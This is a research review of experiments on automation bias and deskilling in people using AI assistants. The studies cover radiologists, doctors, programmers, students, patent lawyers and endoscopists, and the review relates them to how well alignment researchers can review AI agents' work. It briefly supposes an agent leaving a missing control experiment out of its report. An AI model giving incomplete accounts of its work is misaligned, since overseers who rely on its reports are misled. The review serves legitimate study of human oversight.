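The gap between the least and most experienced groups was less than three points when the advice was good and about 26 points when it was bad. A hospital that looked only at assisted results on ordinary days, when the advice was good, would hardly have been able to tell the groups apart. The same could happen in a laboratory where junior and senior researchers both produce good work with a good assistant.

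The percentages compare ratings made with right advice to ratings made with wrong advice, so they don't show how many of the 12 scans the radiologists would have misjudged without advice. As Sánchez points out, an error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings.

A smaller experiment did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. These are errors of omission, like the students' failure to respond when the aid gave no alert. Loss of skill is an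 unlikely explanation, because the same readers found many of these cancers without the AI.

### Doctors given faulty language-model advice

A language model gives reasons as well as answers, and the reasons might help a doctor spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

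Blinded reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors offered sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those offered faulty ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so these gaps appeared even though some doctors didn't use it.

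The course did not fully protect these doctors from deferring to wrong advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether an assistant that is wrong half the time is worse than none. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three of six cases. It gave the faulty advice to both groups to test a warning display, so it measures the effect of the warning, not of the faulty advice.

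Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes on its own. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, avoided this problem by using GPT-4's real output, including its mistakes. They gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists. Some worked alone, while others saw a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

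When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw only that diagnosis and a brief explanation gave the same answer in 25 to 31% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. The figure was 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning and 63 to 80% for those who saw the ranked list. When GPT-4 was right, the radiologists agreed with it at least 75% of the time in every format. So the first two groups were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong, a more encouraging result than the mammography figures.

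The comparison between formats is less reliable than it looks. GPT-4 got different cases wrong in different formats, and with step-by-step reasoning it got only four of the 20 wrong, so the 30% figure is based on just those four. Some of the matching answers will also have been mistakes the radiologists would have made without GPT-4's advice.

In most of these experiments, participants never learn how their cases turned out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave participants this feedback in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. An AI system labelled fictitious patients as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a treatment, when there was no difference between them. Physicians treated the patients one after another and saw the results, which gave them enough information to discover that the labels were wrong, but they struggled to do so. This is a problem for the hope that experiments will correct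 a reviewer's mistakes. A researcher who reads an agent's interpretation before she looks at the data may, like these physicians, let it influence how she interprets the results.

Programming offers a closer comparison with research, since alignment researchers already delegate much of their coding. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, wrote less secure code overall than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

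Codex is long obsolete, so the experiment is weak evidence of how secure AI-assisted code is now. The finding about confidence could still hold. People who had written worse code were more confident in it, which resembles the illusions of understanding that Messeri and Crockett describe. Someone who feels sure of her code has little reason to test it.

### What experience and training protect against

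Experienced people can form their own answer and compare it with the AI's. When the AI's advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study rated more than twice as many scans correctly as the inexperienced ones did, but they still got over half wrong.

An independent opinion is less useful when the AI is right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and could change their diagnosis after seeing the AI's. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. In those cases, professors accepted the AI's answer 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. Clinicians who accepted it were correct 96% of the time.

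The professors rejected more advice, but there is no sign that they were better at choosing which advice to reject. After rejecting the AI's answer, they were correct in 11 of 26 cases, while senior residents were correct in 14 of 30. These numbers are small, so the pattern may not be real.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar result among doctors examining Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and gave a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI's suggestion matched it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and much of the benefit disappeared when the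 lists were biased.

For an alignment team, this makes seniority most valuable on questions that the AI often gets wrong. Seniority could be a handicap on questions where the AI is nearly always right and a senior researcher insists on her own view. Years of experience may also become a weaker sign of skill, since the experienced radiologists of 2023 had presumably built theirs mostly without AI advice.

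In another experiment, Skitka and her colleagues had 144 students do the flight task alone or in pairs. Neither working in pairs nor being told that they must verify every instruction from the aid significantly reduced errors. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them in advance followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 under ordinary training. The explanation made no difference to errors of omission.

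This fits how the two errors arise. A wary person can check a wrong instruction, but silence gives her no particular reason to look. A researcher can likewise dispute an agent's overstated claim about a result, but if the agent fails to mention that a control experiment is missing, she has nothing to dispute, and a second reviewer who reads the same report may miss the gap too.

### When the pair does worse than its better member

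Wrong advice does harm in many fields, though usually less than the most striking experiments suggest. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from health care and other fields. Where they could pool the results, wrong advice from clinical decision software raised the risk of a wrong decision by a relative 26%, so a doctor who would otherwise err in 20 cases out of 100 would err in about 25. The review predates language models. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and judged that research on modern AI-supported work was still limited.

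Some of this deference may not be specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice but believed it came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If people defer to colleagues as readily as to AI, the extra risk from AI assistants comes from how much of the advice they supply and their tendency to repeat the same errors.

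*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments and is the broadest evidence on whether a person and an AI do well together. On average, the pair did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Pairs lost most when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something.

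The likely reason is that someone who is worse than the AI at a task will often misjudge when to overrule it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access would have done much better by copying its answers. Spitzer and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, although step-by-step explanations raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12 points over working without AI.

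Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with some tasks than with others because its advice on them is easier to check. A doctor can check a spot that software marks on a scan by looking at it, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis, but it is plausible. If it is right, an AI's advice helps a reviewer least on fuzzy research tasks.

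Under-reliance is also common outside the laboratory. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in working clinics. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which a language model had raised a serious alert. They rated 92% of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Encouraging these clinicians to be more sceptical would probably have done harm.

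Average performance is too crude a guide to whether assistance will help, however, because whether the person or the AI is better can vary from case to case. In the Spanish simulation, AI assistance raised the share of consultations in which the doctors' shortlist included a correct diagnosis from 62% to 75%. The improvement came from the harder cases. In the easiest quarter, doctors did about eight points worse with the assistant than without it. This was an exploratory analysis of a small study, and it only partly matches the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found across experiments, because the assistant hindered doctors rather than helping them where they already did well alone.

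### From test cases to research review

The experiments probably overstate the damage in some respects, because most organisations would stop using an assistant that was wrong in a third or half of cases. Large trials in real clinics give a better idea of the net effect. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. The AI-supported readings found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method. If readers had also missed many cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers would probably have surfaced before the next screening, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. Readers could still have missed some cancers by deferring to the AI, if it helped them find enough others to outweigh those misses.

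In other respects, the experiments may understate the problem. Participants in a study of AI advice may suspect that some of it is wrong, and they see errors often enough to stay alert. A researcher who has accepted a hundred good results in a row has seen no recent errors to keep them alert.

All of these studies also need an answer key, because nobody can count accepted errors without knowing which advice was wrong. For tasks with clear right answers, an alignment team could build one by planting known errors in work under review. It could hide a bug in an agent's code or remove a failed run from a report, then see who notices. Catching most of the planted bugs would be some evidence that reviewers are paying attention, but weak evidence that they can judge an overall safety assessment, which has no answer key.

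A single session is too short for anyone to lose a skill, so these experiments are not evidence of deskilling. Experimenters can look for deskilling only by taking the assistant away.

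## Experiments that take the AI away and test what was learned

An AI assistant can improve people's work without improving their skills. Experimenters can measure the two separately by giving half the participants an AI for a task and then testing everyone without it. The task shows how well people perform with AI, and the test shows what they learned or can still do alone.

### Learning a new programming library

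In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran such an experiment with 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to finish two short programs, such as a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half could also ask an assistant built on GPT-4o, which saw their code and would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

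Engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The two averages differed by about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen engineer who worked without AI would beat a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. With 26 people in each group, the estimate is rough, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from d = 0.2 to d = 1.3.

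The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The gain was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The engineers without AI learned more even though four of them ran out of time on the second program, which all the AI users finished.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which is worrying because a person who supervises an AI programmer mostly needs to find its mistakes. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned to debug by getting stuck. The median engineer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the AI users, and some of those errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) argues that people acquire skills in general this way, by attempting, failing and revising. The explanation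 is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin did not vary how many errors people met, and they had not planned to compare types of question.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The engineers without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so never-skilling can also affect experienced people when they have to learn something new. Alignment methods change often, and a senior researcher who lets an agent handle an unfamiliar one is in much the same position as the engineers who used AI.

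The session lasted about an hour, and the quiz came minutes after the task, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last. The engineers also had little reason to learn Trio, since they received a flat fee and had instructions to work as fast as possible. Shen and Tamkin expect that coding agents, which demand less from the user than a chatbot does, would reduce learning further. That seems likely for people who never look at the code, but an agent also saves more time, and some people would spend part of it studying what the agent wrote.

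### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups according to how they used the assistant:

| Pattern of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked the AI repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
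| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so this table can't show that asking for explanations lets people learn as much as they would have without AI. Someone who asks how a library works may be more curious than someone who asks for finished code, or may already know enough to ask a good question, and would probably have scored higher either way. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% at the top comes from two people.

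People who typed out the AI's code by hand did not score noticeably differently on the quiz from those who pasted it. If that holds up, a rule that only slows people down would not help them learn.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested simpler work on many more people. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Half or slightly more of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three last problems alone. Participants could skip any problem but lost nothing by guessing wrong, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had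 stopped trying.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group / others | Skipped: AI group / others | Effect on solving (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying answers. This removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, which left the AI group with more people who struggled with fractions.

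Liu and colleagues pointed out this flaw and fixed it in the second experiment by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand. The effect on solving fell from 17 percentage points to six, which is a better estimate for fractions, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Differences in both solving and skipping were clearer in the reading experiment, but it had fewer people and a pretest of only one question.

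In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked the AI users how they had used it. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI access. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest. This pattern matches the one among Shen and Tamkin's engineers.

But the people who had the AI and chose not to use it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group without access. Not using an available assistant is unlikely to improve anyone's skill with fractions, so these people were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the three easy pretest problems missed the difference. The people who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated than the rest, so the harm from asking for answers could be smaller than the comparison suggests.

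Ten minutes is too short for deskilling, whatever the size of the effect. The AI users had practiced less, and some may have resented losing the assistant. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They also suggest that people who don't struggle never find out what they are capable of. They didn't test either idea directly, and they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

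Even a brief drop in effort could matter to a research team. A reviewer usually checks an agent's work soon after using the agent for something else, so she may be least willing to dig through raw data just when she needs to. A break might be enough to restore her effort, but rebuilding a lost skill would take much longer.

### Hints instead of answers

Experimenters have to assign how people use AI to find out whether it changes what they learn. Bastani and colleagues did this in Turkish high schools in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Some students practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, while others used a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the trial, practising with GPT-4 made students worse at solving later problems without it, and the tutor version prevented part of this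 harm.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the tutor version's advantage over ordinary GPT-4 at 0.18 standard deviations. They found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards using the same tool more actively, through restricted tutors, written guidance or a requirement to take notes. Four raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In another, students learned no more from a structured tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the last, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results.

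The way people use AI probably affects what they learn, but by less than the observational comparisons suggest. In Shen and Tamkin's table, the engineers who asked only about concepts scored 26 points higher than those who delegated everything, a gap of more than one standard deviation. Only one of the six randomised experiments produced a gap close to that size.

### Trials in which AI users learned more

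Contractor and Reyes also ran their own trial, in which AI improved learning. They gave 211 students at Middlebury, an American liberal arts college, 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in one group could use ChatGPT and other AI tools. All the students then took a short test without AI. When they came back a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, both unannounced and without AI.

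The group with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later the lead was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and the AI group's unaided essays were better by 0.24 standard deviations. These later differences are less certain (p = 0.07 and 0.08). Some of the lead on the first test may have come from cheating, because more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules. Leaving those students out cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

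These students did well with AI while Shen and Tamkin's engineers did badly, probably in part because the students mostly asked for explanations. Only 9% of the students who used AI, perhaps six or seven people, had it do all the work. Those students' first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than anyone else's. The group is too small for the numbers to be reliable, but the results show how poorly assisted work can reflect what a person has learned.

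Time may be another reason. Almost all of the students used nearly the full 35 minutes, so those who saved time on writing spent more time reading. People who can leave early might stop instead. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) examined ten years of records from an online mathematics platform. College students' learning time on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9% in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The study was observational, but it used graph-based problems, which are harder to hand to an AI, as a comparison. Contractor and Reyes warn that their own result does not mean AI will raise learning overall, because it does not show what students do with the time they save.

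Middlebury was not the only exception, and citing only the studies that found harm leaves out a large part of the evidence. Across 14 other experiments that tested people without AI afterwards, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations from AI access, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Many of these studies used specially designed tutors, which researchers rarely use at work. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British mathematics classes, also reports encouraging immediate results but does not measure longer-term learning.

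The best-known warning about essay writing is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) by Kosmyna and colleagues, whose subtitle describes an "accumulation of cognitive debt" in people who write with an AI assistant. Liu and colleagues share the concern about lost skills but list the study among those limited by small samples. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students wrote slightly better essays a week after using AI. That result is hard to reconcile with a general debt from AI-assisted writing, although one session would leave little time for a debt to build up. For now, Kosmyna and colleagues' study is a reason to run larger and longer trials, but a poor basis for claims about professional researchers.

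Law students who used AI to summarise legal sources, and then had to apply them to a client's problem without it, also did better than students who never had AI. In National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, the researchers who ran the trial write that they had expected the AI group to do worse. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* gives the sample as 91 students. The researchers think the AI helped by improving the summaries, which the later task depended on. If so, the students may have had better material to work from without having become better at legal reasoning.

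At the end of the trial, every student revised a memo with AI. Weak memos improved, but strong ones often got worse. The researchers suggest that AI can dilute careful reasoning, which would be a concern for senior reviewers. Chance could explain some of this pattern. Grades are noisy, so the memos graded highest the first time will include some lucky ones, which tend to score lower when regraded. A comparison group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the drop was due to luck.

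### Whether experts lose skills they already have

Most of these trials test for never-skilling, and Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments measure a drop in performance just after people lose the AI. Neither is evidence that an expert who delegates for a year gets worse at something she used to do well. Observational studies of doctors who perform colonoscopies come closer to testing this, but they did not randomly assign doctors to use AI.

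The best randomised evidence on trained professionals so far comes from patent law. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, gave a random subset of patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* reports that 133 lawyers from 11 American firms took part and 91 completed the whole study. Independent attorneys who didn't know which lawyers had AI scored the AI group's drafts 0.34 standard deviations higher after ten days and 0.38 higher after 90.

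After 90 days, the lawyers also reviewed a patent application without AI. This task is much closer to a safety reviewer's job than a quiz on a Python library is, because the reviewer has to spot omissions and claims that don't match the invention. According to The Signal, a newsletter, the lawyers who had used AI did better on this review by 0.32 standard deviations, and those with at least seven years of experience did better by 0.45. Three months of using an assistant evidently did not weaken the senior lawyers' judgment and may have improved it.

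Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, states that the AI group was also trained in how best to use AI for patent drafting, so some of the seniors' improvement may have come from the training. Nearly a third of the lawyers did not finish, which could bias the comparison if different kinds of people dropped out of each group. Google paid for the trial and had existing patent work with the firms. A lawyer with a drafting tool still does much of the drafting, whereas a researcher who hands an agent a whole experiment may do none of the work.

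Junior lawyers benefited more than seniors while they had the AI, but on the unaided review they did no better on average than juniors who had worked without it. Their scores were also more spread out, with more good results and more poor ones. The sample is too small to show whether juniors need a foundation before they can learn from AI, though the wider spread fits that idea. PyTorchKR's *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the trial, reports that only 24 juniors did the review, 17 who had worked with AI and seven who had not. With groups that small, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the trial could have missed a large loss among juniors, or a gain as big as the seniors'.

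People in these trials sometimes judged their learning quite well. Shen and Tamkin's AI users reported learning less than the other engineers did, and some said afterwards that they had been lazy. Contractor and Reyes's AI users estimated that AI had raised their scores on the later test by 3.0 points, close to the true 3.9. Students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, quotes Autor warning young professionals to "beware of the illusion of competence". A junior who sees only her assisted drafts could still easily overrate herself, as Messeri and Crockett would predict.

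### Designing a trial for trained researchers

A trial on alignment researchers would have to randomize who delegates work to AI. If researchers chose for themselves, the heaviest users might be the busiest, or those already losing interest in the details, and a later difference in skill would be weak evidence that delegation caused it. The trial would also need a test without AI at the start, because experienced researchers differ so much in skill that a small loss would otherwise be hard to see.

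Laboratories would be reluctant to take AI away from half their staff for months, and the staff might not comply. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In another, about a quarter did so despite a stricter warning. Screen recordings solved the problem for a one-hour session, but few researchers would agree to be recorded for half a year. If a quarter of the comparison group used AI as much as the group allowed to use it, the measured effect would shrink by about a quarter.

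A more practical design would randomise which task researchers delegate. Half could let agents read model transcripts while analysing experimental results themselves, and the other half could do the reverse. Nobody would have to give up AI altogether, and each half would serve as a comparison for the other. But practice at one task might keep people good at the other, so the trial could miss a loss that would appear if they delegated both.

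Participants would have to use the AI for months, and nobody knows how many. Research judgment that took ten years to build may not fade noticeably in three months, so a single early test could be falsely reassuring. Testing every few months for a year or more would show when a decline began, if there was one.

Participants should take one test on the day they lose the AI and another a week or two later. If their scores start low but recover within days, the problem was probably lack of effort or rustiness. If scores stay low, people have lost something that takes longer to rebuild. Knowing how long recovery takes would also help a team work out how much practice its reviewers need before an important safety decision.

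The test should resemble the judgments that the alignment plans leave to people. The researchers being tested could look for planted errors in an agent's report, or predict whether a published result held up in a replication whose outcome the experimenters know. They should do some of these tasks both alone and with an AI assistant, since real reviewers would have one. If people who had lost unaided skill still caught as many errors with the assistant, the loss would matter less for safety. None of the trials above checked whether they do.

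Finally, a trial like this would need about 175 researchers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. A starting test whose scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the final scores would reduce this to about 90. Even that is about twice as many people as completed the whole patent trial, so several laboratories would probably have to run the experiment together.

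## Endoscopists before and after AI assistance

Colonoscopy records can partly replace the long trial that alignment researchers would be reluctant to join. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and slowly withdraws it, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Experienced endoscopists have done this thousands of times. AI software can now help by marking anything on the screen that looks like a growth. If a hospital runs the software only on some days, its ordinary records show how the same experts work without it.

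The usual measure of endoscopists' work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients has a rate of 30%, however many she finds in each patient. Hospitals already track this rate because higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

A doctor's adenoma detection rate depends on her patients as well as her skill. If her patients get younger, her rate will probably fall even if she is as good as ever. The rate also doesn't measure the share of adenomas she finds, because nobody knows how many she missed.

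### The fall in four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the software switched on or off automatically by date. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

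Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. That left 1,443 colonoscopies:

| Outcome without AI | Before (795 patients) | After (648 patients) | p-value |
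|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.009 |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.92 |
| Patients with a cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.35 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Most of the endoscopists did worse than before, and four improved.

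None of the other outcomes changed significantly. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, as before. They found only 14 cancers across both periods, too few to show whether they had started to miss any. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, points out that cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small growths. If the doctors did get worse, the additional adenomas they missed were probably mostly small.

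The results from the days with AI are harder to interpret. The same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients when the software was on, so they did no better with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by about eight points. Perhaps the doctors had become so much worse that AI could not make up the loss. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would also have fallen, both with and without AI.

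### What else changed that winter

The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. All four centres introduced the software within three weeks of each other, so any other change that winter could have affected all of them at once.

At least one such change occurred. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in unrecorded ways. For 37% of the patients in the main comparison, the records lack the reason for the examination.

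The recorded differences between the groups would partly offset each other. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but its median age was three years lower, which makes adenomas less likely. Adjusting for sex, age over 60 and alarm symptoms such as bleeding barely changed the result, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after AI was introduced.

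The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Zhou (2025) notes in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that withdrawal time could significantly affect the detection rate. If the endoscopists were hurrying to clear a waiting list, they could have found fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to AI.

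Zhou adds that the overall detection rate without AI was 25.7%, well below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to doctors with higher rates. Within Poland, however, rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, including a drop of 12 percentage points from 39.7% at the top centre. UCSF CODEX concludes that top performers may be most at risk of losing skill.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, regression to the mean. A centre that had an unusually lucky autumn will tend to look worse in winter regardless, and the same could be true of individual doctors. The five women's combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. On these figures, the five women account for about two thirds of the shortfall. Luck can explain whose rate fell furthest, but it explains the average fall less well, since there is no sign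 that anyone picked these centres because they had just had a good autumn.

The researchers seem to have become less confident in their finding. The Hospitalist quotes them saying that the decrease "points to a genuine change in behavior". In December 2025 they replied to several critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter has the same title as the study. They described their work as hypothesis-generating, which fits the evidence better, and asked for trials to determine whether the effect was real.

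### Two studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre for three years. The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked performance over time with a cumulative sum chart, a running total of how far results are above or below an expected rate. A lasting decline would appear as a bend in the line.

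The study found no decline in detection rates in colonoscopies done without AI. Endoscopists who had detection rates of at least 25% before AI arrived improved even in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the improvement, because it would normally lower the rates of people selected for high rates.

An editorial in the journal that published the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but listed reasons for caution. The study covered one centre and no beginners, and developers of the AI system were on the research team. The editorial also says the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but every endoscopist in that study was highly experienced.

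A letter from other doctors, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), describes a less reassuring pattern in the same data. Endoscopists without AI found significantly more medium and large adenomas than those with AI, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors by drawing attention to tiny growths. That would be a serious problem with AI assistance, but it wouldn't be deskilling, because the doctors did better once the AI was off. Cancers are usually hard to miss, so the difference may also mean that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching.

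*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, planned in advance, in which thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase and performed 5,013 in total. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, because this doesn't require laboratory results.

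| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced: over 1,000 past colonoscopies (6 people) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced: 100 to 1,000 (7 people) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their overall rate was higher afterwards than at the start, largely because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase. After adjusting for which doctor did each procedure, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). This analysis did not adjust for changes in the patients. The last group was older and included fewer people with inflammatory bowel disease, who tended to have fewer polyps. Both changes would tend to raise the rate, so they could hide a small decline. The experienced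 doctors' results did not change significantly in any phase. From start to finish, the rate rose for three of the six and fell for the other three.

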